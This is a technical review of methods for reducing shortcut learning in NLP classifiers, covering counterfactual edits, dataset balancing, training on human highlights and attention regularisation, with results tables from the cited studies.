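An editor can also change the wrong part of a text. Suppose a label rates how a beer smells, and beers that smell good usually taste good too. If an editor reverses the comment about taste, leaves the comment about smell unchanged and flips the label, taste predicts the label as well as it did before. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), which studies automatic edits, points out that replacing the comment about taste with nonsense does less harm than reversing it. The nonsense adds noise, but taste no longer predicts the label in the edited examples.

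*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) finds another limit to edits that change a supposedly irrelevant property but keep the label. The editor has to guess the context, for example that a positive tone comes from a straightforward reviewer who likes the product. Even if the editor always assumes the most likely context, the model may not learn to ignore the property.

### How often should an edit change the label?

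Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a broader definition of a spurious correlation. They argue that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, because a word's effect depends on its context. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review. They call a task like this a competency problem, and they treat any correlation between a single word and the label in a dataset as an artifact.

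In one model of how artifacts arise, a person draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever "amazing" appears with a negative label, the person rejects the example with probability *r* and draws another. Among the accepted examples that contain "amazing", the share with a positive label is 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the share is 67%, however many examples the person collects.

More data even makes weak artifacts easier to detect. If *r* is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. In 100 examples, nobody could distinguish this from chance, but in 10,000 it is about five standard errors from 50%. A large dataset can therefore contain many slight but reliable correlations. Hiring more annotators helps only if their biases differ, because shared habits don't average out.

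Gardner and colleagues then analyze how edits affect such a bias. The effect depends on a word's edit sensitivity, which is how often the label changes among edited examples that contain the word. Under strong independence assumptions, the edited examples are unbiased if the label changes half of the time. Otherwise, they are unbiased only if the original data was unbiased or if every edit changes every feature, which is impossible with real sentences.

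This result concerns the edited examples alone, so it doesn't contradict the practice of always reversing the label. Suppose editors leave "amazing" in place and always reverse the label. If 67% of the originals with this word are positive, 33% of the edits will be, so the combined set is balanced. Training on the edits alone would just reverse the artifact.

Real edits vary in their sensitivity. For edits to a set of yes/no questions, the median edit sensitivity was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions was correlated with the answer more than chance would explain. For edits to film reviews, the median was 1.00, and the edited reviews had artifacts about as strong as those in the originals. Gardner and colleagues don't think that human editors can meet their independence assumptions. For example, an editor who inserts "no" mainly to create contradictions violates them. They offer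 their result as a guideline for monitoring edits.

Eisenstein objects to putting "pizza" and "amazing" in the same category. Some group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group for whom "amazing" is an insult. A word can also matter even when its counts are balanced. If half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses the meaning. The causal definition seems more useful for choosing what to remove, because it doesn't count words like "delicious" as spurious. The statistical definition has a practical advantage, since anyone can check it by counting.

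### Can balancing a dataset remove every shortcut?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough. In their example, a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, so every word appears once with each label. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and it would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". An editor who started with the two "very" phrases and reversed their meaning by changing "very" to "not" would produce this same dataset, so the objection also applies to counterfactual edits.

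Balancing pairs of words as well would remove this shortcut, but if "not good" appeared equally often with both labels, no model could learn from the data what it means. A model could learn nothing from a dataset that balanced every combination of words up to the length of its longest document.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that every such correlation should be removed. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. Suppose an editor changes "She opened the gift and smiled" to "She opened the gift and frowned" and reverses the label. The pair teaches the model that gifts are irrelevant to happiness, which is true of these two sentences but unhelpful when a text mentions only the gift. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do not want models to fall back on.

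This argument is strong against perfect balance but weaker against the modest balancing that a few thousand edits produce. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation. They leave open whether some amount of balancing would remove the harmful correlations and keep enough of the useful ones. Edits are also more selective than balancing every word, because the words that editors change keep their association with the label.

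### What the linear models leave out

A linear model gives each feature one fixed weight, which works for "pizza" but fails for "not". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so its weight should be zero. In NLI, removing "not" often changes the label, but "not" alone doesn't determine it. Negation therefore has high necessity and low sufficiency, and no fixed weight is right for it.

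They tested whether balancing works equally well for both types, using the language model RoBERTa-large and data from MultiNLI. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks added to the end of some hypotheses. The necessary feature was word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained on one group and tested on the other. The exclamation marks made little difference. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data.

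Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may require only the knowledge that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap example may require the knowledge that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels doesn't supply this knowledge, so training also requires enough examples of the rarer combinations. Edits could provide some of them, but only if editors vary what they change.

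The linear models also treat the features as already separate, so an editor can alter *x₁* without changing *x₂*. A crowdworker can only alter words, and one word can belong to both features, as "no" does in NLI. New words also introduce correlations that neither linear model includes. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and acknowledge a gap between the models' variables and real text. They test its predictions by replacing marked and unmarked words with random ones.

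The models also assume that the shortcut fails in a new domain, when it sometimes still works. Kaushik and colleagues note that a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews may be useless for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks. A model that had learned to ignore genre would lack a useful clue on audiobook reviews.

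## Does training a model to find the highlighted words make it more robust?

One way to use highlights is to train the model to find the highlighted words, or to depend on them, while it learns the labels. In the main test of this approach, highlights helped sentiment classifiers do better on reviews from other sources but brought no clear benefit in natural language inference, where one model got worse.

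### Less confidence without the evidence

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. For each highlight in a review, they made a contrast document by deleting only that highlight. They required the classifier to give the review's label a lower score on the contrast document than on the original.

Let *x_i* be the vector of words in review *i*, *y_i* its label (+1 or −1), *v_ij* the same review without its *j*-th highlight, and *w* the classifier's weights. Training minimises

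½‖*w*‖² + *C*·Σ *ξ_i* + *C_contrast*·Σ *ξ_ij*

subject to two constraints, with every *ξ* at least zero:

- *w*·*x_i*·*y_i* ≥ 1 − *ξ_i*
- *w*·(*x_i* − *v_ij*)·*y_i* ≥ *μ*(1 − *ξ_ij*)

The constraint on *x_i* alone is the ordinary SVM constraint that each review should fall on the correct side of the boundary by some margin. The new constraint, on *x_i* − *v_ij*, requires that deleting a highlight lower the score for the correct label by at least *μ*. Because labels and highlights both contain mistakes, each *ξ* lets an example miss its target in exchange for a penalty. Once the new constraint is divided by *μ*, (*x_i* − *v_ij*)/*μ* works much like an extra training example with label *y_i*, so standard SVM software can solve the problem.

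In the invented review of a horror film with a dull script, deleting "dull" changes only that word, so the constraint forces "dull" to count against the film but places no limit on "horror". The weight on "horror" can fall only indirectly. Once "dull" and "bored" account for more of the score, less weight on "horror" is necessary, and the penalty on ‖*w*‖² favours reducing unnecessary weights.

With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on other reviews from the same collection rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlights on just half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%. Keeping a random part of the highlights in every review worked about as well as keeping all the highlights in part of the reviews, so annotators may not need to be thorough. But an ordinary SVM did worse when trained on the highlights alone than when trained on full reviews. This comparison puts training on highlights at a slight disadvantage,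 because the test reviews were full reviews, with many words the classifier had not been trained on.

### One encoder with two outputs

Joint training applies the idea to neural networks. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, used BERT as a shared encoder, which turns each word into a vector that reflects its context. One output layer predicts the label from these vectors, and another, the tagger, predicts which words an annotator would highlight. The tagger is a conditional random field, which scores neighbouring words together and so tends to mark whole phrases. For a text *x* with label *y* and highlights *e*, the model maximises

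*p*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*)·*p*(*e* | *x*, *y*).

A review without highlights still contributes the factor *p*(*y* | *x*), so researchers can combine many labelled reviews with a few highlighted ones. Highlights can influence the label because training adjusts the shared encoder in response to tagging errors. But the label layer still uses the whole text, so the encoder could learn that "horror" is not evidence while the label layer continues to rely on it.

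Training a model to tag the highlighted words barely improved its in-domain accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues had 25,000 reviews with labels and 1,200 with highlights, and adding the tagger raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.3%. The labels helped the tagger more, raising its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 42.6 to 45.4. This suited the researchers' goal of showing users the evidence for a prediction.

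### Classifying from the extracted words alone

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) use a stricter method, extract-then-classify, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They split the work between three models. A support model learns the labels from full texts, and the researchers score each word by its importance to the model's predictions. An extractor then learns to pick out the words with the highest scores. Finally, the researchers train and test a new classifier on the extracted words alone.

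Human highlights are optional here. Without them, the extractor learns from a support model that may itself rely on shortcuts, so it could pass "horror" on to the final classifier. Using highlights adds a loss that penalises the extractor for disagreeing with the annotators, which discourages it from selecting "horror".

A classifier given 30% of each film review reached an F1 score of 0.94, against 0.95 for one given the whole review. Adding human highlights helped slightly on abstracts of medical trials and not at all on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. These tests were in-domain too.

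### From film reviews to Amazon, Yelp and Twitter

Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) ran the missing out-of-domain tests in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*. They used BERT and ELECTRA, another pretrained model from the same period. Both are much smaller than today's language models, so the results may not carry over. They trained the models on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

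| Test set | BERT, labels only | BERT, joint | BERT, extract | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, joint | ELECTRA, extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (in-domain) | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Edited film reviews | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Short film-review snippets (SST-2) | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
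| Amazon reviews | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |

Neither method improved ELECTRA's in-domain accuracy, but extract-then-classify raised its accuracy on Yelp by 15.7 points and joint training raised it by 5.6. Testing only in-domain would have hidden this benefit. BERT gained about 4 points in-domain, so some of its improvement elsewhere may come from being a better sentiment classifier overall, not from greater robustness.

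The large gains from extraction are all on Amazon and Yelp. On the other three tests, extraction lowered accuracy slightly in five of six comparisons. The edited film reviews are the most direct check on shortcuts, since little but the sentiment should differ from the originals. Extraction helped neither model there, and joint training added about 2 points to each, although both models were already near 90% and had little room to improve. The gains on Yelp and Amazon are more likely to come from removing words about details such as dishes and parking than from removing genre words like "horror", which can't explain much of the improvement. Removing those details leaves general words of praise or complaint, which look much the same in a film review.

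Katakkar and colleagues also tried the SVM with contrast documents. Accuracy rose from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp, from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon and from 49.7% to 65.6% on SST-2. It rose at every training set size. With only 300 highlighted reviews, the SVM scored 72.0% on Yelp, well above its score with 1,200 reviews and no highlights. But on Amazon, SST-2 and the tweets, the ordinary SVM stayed within a point of 50% and hardly varied between runs, as it would if it gave nearly every text the same label. Part of the improvement may come from fixing that fault.

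### How many reviews need highlights?

Highlighting 300 of the 1,200 reviews gave most of the benefit of joint training. Averaged over the five out-of-domain tests, BERT's accuracy was 80.5% with no highlights, 84.6% with highlights on 300 reviews and 82.7% with highlights on all 1,200. The corresponding averages for ELECTRA were 76.8%, 79.8% and 80.1%.

Oddly, BERT did worse with more highlights. On tweets, it scored 77.8% with a quarter of the highlights and 73.2% with all of them. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the number of highlights changes the balance between the label loss and the tagging loss, so using fewer highlights works like putting less weight on tagging. If they are right, the full set might help at least as much once that weight is tuned. A control with random words highlighted would also be useful, because some of the gain could come from having any second task rather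 than from the words the annotators marked.

The finding that a fraction is enough fits the SVM results of Zaidan and colleagues, who got most of their gain from highlighting half of the reviews. But both results come from the same collection of film reviews, and mostly from the highlights of one very diligent annotator.

### Why did inference not benefit?

For NLI, Katakkar and colleagues trained on 6,318 pairs, half entailment and half contradiction, with highlights from e-SNLI. They tested on SNLI pairs in which an editor had rewritten the premise or hypothesis, and on both test sets of MultiNLI. The scores are F1, again averaged over five seeds.

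| Test set | BERT, labels only | BERT, joint | BERT, extract | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, joint | ELECTRA, extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 88.7 | 89.8 | 77.7 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Rewritten premises | 62.9 | 66.6 | 57.9 | 80.8 | 78.0 | 72.2 |
| Rewritten hypotheses | 76.9 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 79.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 69.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
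| MultiNLI, mismatched | 71.5 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 75.7 |

BERT gained a few points from joint training on the rewritten pairs, but its scores varied so much between seeds that the gain could be chance. ELECTRA's scores fell on every test. With all 6,318 pairs and their highlights, it scored lower on matched MultiNLI than it did with 1,500 pairs and labels alone (81.9 against 82.8). Its scores fell just as much when only a quarter of the pairs had highlights.

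Katakkar and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how consistently a word indicates the same label. In film reviews, "amazing" is usually praise. In NLI, the same word may be evidence for entailment in one pair and for contradiction in another, so learning to notice it doesn't help much. In support, they report that annotators highlighted 21.37% of the distinct words in the film review training set at least once, compared with 79.54% in the NLI training set.

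The idea is sensible, but these percentages are poor evidence for it, because a word that occurs often has more chances to be highlighted. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports that highlights cover 21% of the text in e-SNLI. If annotators marked that share of words at random, a word that occurs seven times would have an 81% chance of being highlighted at least once (1 − 0.79⁷). Ordinary highlights cover about 7.5% of a film review, so a word that occurs three times would have a 21% chance. Random marking could produce both percentages, depending on how often words recur in the two datasets.

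A second measurement fits the explanation badly. For each new sentiment dataset, Katakkar and colleagues checked how many of the highlighted words that occur in it still appeared mostly with the same label. On Amazon, only 47.6% did, no better than chance, yet extraction improved BERT most there. On SST-2, 66.5% did, and extraction made BERT slightly worse. They don't report this figure for NLI, where the explanation predicts that words change labels most often.

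Unstable word meanings would also explain only why highlights didn't help, not why ELECTRA did worse. Katakkar and colleagues found one way highlights might do harm. The word overlap between premise and hypothesis, measured by Jaccard similarity, averaged 0.25 for entailment and 0.16 for contradiction. When only highlighted words were counted, the gap widened to 0.30 against 0.09. A model that concentrates on these words could therefore learn to rely more on overlap as a sign of entailment. The HANS challenge set is designed to expose this shortcut, so testing on it would show whether this happened.

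With extraction, ELECTRA's in-domain NLI score fell from 96.0 to 85.4, so the extracted words evidently left out information the classifier needed. The relation between two sentences is hard to recover from a few words. These failures may also be due more to the training methods than to NLI highlights themselves. Katakkar and colleagues acknowledge that Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) reported gains on SNLI and MultiNLI when they used highlights to guide a model's attention.

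### Extractors can choose the wrong words

An extractor protects the classifier only if it leaves out misleading text. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by adding a sentence to each test passage that resembled the question but was irrelevant to the answer. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried." The table shows scores before and after the addition on a fact-checking dataset (FEVER) and two question-answering datasets.

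| | Full text | Extraction without human highlights | Extraction with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

For SQuAD, the "human highlight" was the sentence containing the correct answer. Chen and colleagues stress that highlights made the drops in accuracy larger, but this was mostly because the models trained with them started higher. After the addition, the extraction models scored about the same with and without highlights, so the highlights improved ordinary accuracy but left robustness roughly unchanged. Joint training didn't help either, with accuracy on FEVER falling from 91.9% to 77.1%.

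This may be because the extractor trained on highlights selected the added sentence more often. When that sentence came at the start of a FEVER passage, this extractor selected it 88% of the time, compared with 56% for the one trained without highlights. Human highlights in FEVER mark sentences that closely match the claim, so an extractor can imitate them by matching words. Chen and colleagues then added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training passage and trained the extractor to leave them out. Accuracy on the attacked FEVER passages rose from 81.4% to 86.1%. The earlier training seems to have lacked examples of what to ignore, which can be made without human annotation.

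Extraction can even create a shortcut that wasn't in the data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied extractors trained alongside the classifier, without human highlights. If the extractor picks full stops from positive beer reviews and commas from negative ones, the classifier can learn to predict the label from the punctuation, which reinforces the extractor's choice. In one experiment, a classifier trained on a random 10% of each review reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real sentiment.

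Memorisation could account for that result, since the first classifier did poorly on new reviews. Liu and colleagues have more convincing evidence from an attacker they trained to pick out fragments of a review that made the classifier give the opposite label. The attacker usually succeeded, but after they trained the classifier to treat such fragments as uninformative, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%. The extracted words also agreed better with human highlights. On reviews of a beer's appearance, for instance, the F1 score for agreement rose from 48.8 to 57.8.

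Human highlights should make this collusion harder, because the annotators weren't choosing words to help a classifier. But their choices can also reveal the label. In e-SNLI, annotators were not allowed to highlight the premise of a neutral pair, so neutral pairs are easy to recognise. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) adapted BERT to text reduced to these highlights. It got nearly every label right, which they attribute to leaks of this kind. A new pair comes without highlights, so an extractor trained to imitate the annotators must first predict the label, perhaps by using the old shortcuts.

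### Which highlights are worth learning from?

Carton and colleagues also asked which highlights would help a model if it could find them perfectly. On MultiRC, BERT answered 68% of questions correctly from the full passage and 74% from the human highlights alone, even though it had not been trained on shortened passages. The advantage disappeared once the researchers deleted about 40% of the highlighted words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A model trained to find highlights should therefore err on the side of selecting too many words, but a standard loss penalises an extra word as heavily as a missing one.

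When BERT saw only the highlights, it answered 26% of the questions incorrectly, though it would have answered about a quarter of those correctly from the full passage. The highlights therefore turned about 7% of all answers from right to wrong, but they improved roughly twice as many.

Carton and colleagues used these findings to change extract-then-classify. They penalised missed words more heavily and, for longer passages, extracted whole sentences. They also let the classifier keep the full text, with each word tagged as chosen by the extractor or not. With this last change, the classifier is no longer guaranteed to ignore the unchosen words, but it can still use evidence that the extractor missed.

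| | BERT, full text | Standard extraction with highlights | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The gains were statistically significant on every dataset except e-SNLI, though picking the best of 72 versions for each dataset probably exaggerates them somewhat. Ignoring the highlights that misled BERT did not help on any dataset, possibly because it left the extractor with fewer examples. All of these tests were in-domain, so they show that better use of highlights can raise accuracy, but not that it removes shortcuts.

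A model that is good at finding highlights is not necessarily a better classifier either. Kamp and colleagues trained taggers on six datasets using four small language models, including ModernBERT. They found no correlation between how well a tagger learned the highlights and how closely the highlighted words alone reproduced a model's confidence in the label.

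## Does steering a model's attention towards highlighted words remove shortcuts?

Training a model to tag highlighted words does not stop its label layer from relying on other words. Attention regularisation is more direct because it penalises the classifier when its attention differs from the highlights. It has improved natural language inference slightly and sentiment classification more, but random words often work about as well as human highlights. Human highlights have a clearer advantage over random words against a strong planted cue, although they weaken the shortcut without removing it.

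### From highlights to a training loss

BERT and similar models process a text in layers, each of which updates every word's vector by mixing in a weighted average of all the words' vectors. The weights, called attention, are positive and add up to 1. Each layer has several sets of weights, called heads. BERT adds a classification token to the start of the text and predicts the label from that token's final vector. The token's attention in the last layer therefore shows which positions feed most directly into the label.

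Attention regularisation has four steps:

1. Take the classification token's attention to each word, *a_i*, usually from the last layer and averaged over heads.
2. Turn the highlights into a target distribution. If *e_i* is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other, the target is *d_i* = *e_i* / Σ *e_k*.
3. Measure the gap between *a* and *d*.
4. Add the gap to the ordinary training loss: *L* = *L_task* + *λ*·*L_gap*.

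Only training requires highlights, so the finished model can label ordinary text.

Suppose a negative review reads "Dull horror film, boring script", and an annotator highlights "dull" and "boring". The target is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0). The table compares a model that attends mostly to "horror" with one that attends mostly to the highlighted words.

| | Attends to "horror" | Attends to the highlights |
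|---|---|---|
| Attention to the five words | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05 |
| Squared error, Σ (*a_i* − *d_i*)² | 0.62 | 0.035 |
| Absolute error, Σ \|*a_i* − *d_i*\| | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| KL divergence, Σ *d_i* ln(*d_i*/*a_i*) | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Order loss | 1.28 | 0 |

If the first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, its task loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. With squared error and *λ* = 1, the total loss is 0.84, so most of it comes from the attention term even though the model predicts the correct label.

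The measures penalise different things. If the first model's attention to the three unmarked words were spread evenly among them, the squared error would fall to 0.53, but the absolute error and KL divergence would not change. Squared error therefore penalises attention more heavily when it is concentrated on one unmarked word, such as "horror". Order loss only requires every highlighted word to get more attention than every unmarked one, so it is more tolerant of imperfect highlights.

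The right value of *λ* depends on how the gap is measured and on the length of the text. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated the gaps for an untrained BERT on film reviews averaging 489 tokens. The KL divergence was 0.084, but the squared error, averaged over tokens, was only 0.0000008. The task loss for a guess between two labels is about 0.69, so with *λ* = 1 the squared error would have almost no effect. They therefore rescaled each gap to match the task loss before choosing *λ*.

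### Losses on gradients

The same idea works with other measures of a word's importance. A common one is the gradient, which measures how much a label's score would change if a word's input vector changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input vector gives the word an importance score. In a linear classifier, this score is exactly what the word contributes to the prediction, so penalising it for "horror" directly shrinks the weight on "horror". In a deep network, the gradient describes only small changes to one particular text, so deleting a word with a low score may still change the prediction.

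In an early example, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Andrew Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients on parts of the input that a person had marked as irrelevant. Later versions for text use highlights to set a target importance for every word, so they also push up the importance of the highlighted words.

### Early gains in inference and hate speech

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on all 550,000 SNLI training pairs, with a squared-error loss on its attention. The attention targets combined the words that e-SNLI's crowdworkers highlighted with the words in the written explanations. They supervised three attention heads in the last layer, which worked better than supervising all twelve. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 25 random seeds.

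| Test set | Labels only | With attention regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI, hard subset | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI (deliberately difficult pairs) | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains on SNLI and MultiNLI were small but statistically significant. The gain on HANS was not significant after correcting for testing on several datasets. DeBERTa, a stronger model, improved only from 92.59% to 92.69% on SNLI.

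As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the attention targets within each premise and each hypothesis. BERT then did worse than when trained on labels alone, scoring 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on the hard subset, so the choice of highlighted words mattered. They suggest that highlights help by drawing attention to the premise, which a hypothesis-only shortcut ignores. When they supervised all twelve heads, the share of attention on the premise and the separator after it rose from 23% to 51%. But shuffling the targets within each sentence leaves the premise's total share of the target unchanged, so the shift towards the premise can't explain the gain by itself.

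Steering attention seems to have removed little of the shortcut. When BERT was trained on labels alone, its accuracy was 10.4 points lower on the hard subset than on the whole test set. With attention regularisation, the gap was 10.0 points.

A common shortcut in hate speech detection is to treat any mention of a group, such as "gay" or "muslim", as a sign of abuse. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab and had crowdworkers label them as hateful, offensive or normal. Two or three workers then highlighted the words in each hateful or offensive post that justified its label.

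The team averaged these marks and applied a softmax, which makes each target weight proportional to exp(*e_i*/*τ*). Lowering *τ* shifts more of the target weight to highlighted words. In the five-word example, the two highlighted words would get 64% of the weight with *τ* = 1 and 99% with *τ* = 0.2. For normal posts, which had no highlights, the target spread attention evenly.

Mathew and colleagues measured bias using AUC, the chance that a model gives a random abusive post a higher score than a random normal one. In the most direct test of the shortcut, the normal posts mention a group and the abusive posts don't, so a model that reacts to group names gets the order wrong. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) list the results alongside their own in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. Training with highlights raised BERT's AUC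 on this test from 0.709 to 0.745. When both kinds of post mentioned the group, AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.807. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 69.0% to 69.8%.

Oddly, BERT's attention matched the highlights less well after this training, and its F1 score fell from 0.497 to 0.411. Eilertsen and colleagues got a much closer match, 0.651, by supervising a single head and applying the attention loss only to abusive posts, but their model scored lower than the earlier one on both bias tests, at 0.718 and 0.714. It did better when the abusive posts mentioned a group and the normal posts didn't (0.835 against 0.763), but reacting to group names raises the score on that test. Eilertsen and colleagues also used their own split of the data, so small differences may mean little.

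One possible reason is that the highlights include the shortcut. "White" was among the three content words that crowdworkers highlighted most in offensive posts. A model that matches such highlights more closely could become more dependent on group names.

### Larger gains on unfamiliar reviews

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared six ways of measuring the gap, using both attention and gradients. They trained BigBird, a relative of BERT that can read long documents, on short film-review snippets from SST. None of the methods significantly improved in-domain accuracy. But when the gap was measured as absolute error on attention, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp reviews and from 89.8% to 96.2% on full-length film reviews. Contrast consistency, the share of film reviews for which the model labels both the original and an edited version correctly, rose from 73.9%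 to 81.3%.

These averages come from only three seeds, and the standard deviation for the model trained on labels alone was almost 7 points on the full-length reviews. More highlights didn't reliably help. With a gradient loss, the model scored 92.4% on those reviews when a random 5% of the snippets had highlights, but 89.8% when 50% did, the same as with no highlights.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran a similar comparison with the same model, training data and loss, but with 15 seeds. The gain on full-length film reviews shrank to about 2 points (F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1), and the gain on Yelp was 0.7 points. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly.

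In natural language inference, Joshi, Chan and colleagues raised F1 on MultiNLI from 46.2 to 50.3 with attention and to 52.4 with gradients. These scores are low compared with the roughly 72% accuracy of the BERT that Stacey and colleagues trained on labels alone, so the model had a lot of room for general improvement. Contrast consistency barely changed, rising from 16.8% to 18.0% with attention and to 17.5% with gradients.

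For sentiment, a dictionary may be able to replace much of the human highlighting. Joshi, Chan and colleagues replaced the human highlights with marks on words listed in two published sentiment dictionaries. With absolute error on attention, accuracy was 94.7% on Yelp and 94.3% on full-length film reviews, and contrast consistency was 83.5%. All three figures are close to those with human highlights, and contrast consistency is slightly better. The dictionaries worked less well on a set of artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling names.

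### Do regularised models rely on the highlighted words?

A model's attention can match the highlights while its predictions still depend on other words. By the last layer, the vector at each position contains information from the rest of the text. In the five-word example, an early layer could mix information about "horror" into the vector for "dull". The last layer could then attend mostly to "dull", which would keep the loss low, while the predicted label still depended on "horror".

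Ferreira and colleagues looked for this problem using measures of importance that the training loss didn't target. Two of these, ALTI and DecompX, trace each word's influence through all the layers. For each measure, the table gives the percentage chance that a random highlighted word ranks above a random unmarked one. The last two columns give F1 on new data.

| Training | Last-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | Full-length film reviews | Yelp |
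|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Ordinary loss on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Strict limit on the last-layer gap | 87.6 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Strict limit on the gap across all layers | 63.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

The ordinary loss more than doubled the score for last-layer attention, but it raised the ALTI score only slightly and left the DecompX score unchanged. To force a deeper change, Ferreira and colleagues combined the attention from all layers and kept the gap between this combined attention and the highlights close to the smallest they could achieve. The highlighted words then became more important on every measure, but F1 fell on all four out-of-domain test sets, and in-domain F1 dropped from 94.4 to 91.1. Greater reliance on the highlighted words therefore doesn't seem to explain why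 the ordinary regularised models improved.

The strict limit is an extreme setting, and a looser one might reduce accuracy less. The tests also contained no known shortcut. If the pretrained model already relied very little on words like "horror", ignoring unmarked words would bring little benefit and could discard useful evidence.

### Random words often help as much

Herrewijnen and colleagues tested whether the benefit depends on which words the loss favours. For each training text, they picked as many random words as annotators had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted words where possible. They then compared using these random words as the attention target with using the human highlights, on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection (deciding whether a text is for or against something).

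Steering attention towards random words often improved results about as much as steering it towards highlighted words. BERT trained on 500 film reviews with labels alone had an F1 of 0.53 on Yelp. Using KL divergence to steer attention raised F1 to 0.80 with highlights and 0.78 with random words. With absolute error instead, random words did better than highlights, at 0.72 against 0.64. With all 1,472 training reviews, F1 was 0.79 for labels alone and 0.80 for KL divergence with either highlights or random words.

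Herrewijnen and colleagues think the attention loss acts as noise that makes it harder for a model to memorise a small training set. To test this, they trained models on shuffled labels, which a model can fit only by memorising them. BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps without the attention loss but did not overfit with it, whether the target came from highlights or random words. Models trained with a different loss, which spread attention evenly over every text, did about as well as models trained on labels alone. This also fits the explanation, because an even target adds no random variation between texts.

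The paper describes the random-word baseline as unexplored, but Stacey and colleagues tested a close equivalent, shuffled targets, which lowered accuracy. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Overfitting is a much more serious problem with 500 reviews than with 550,000 sentence pairs, where noise is more likely to reduce accuracy. Herrewijnen and colleagues did not test natural language inference, so their result casts more doubt on the gains on sentiment tasks than on the small gains on SNLI and MultiNLI.

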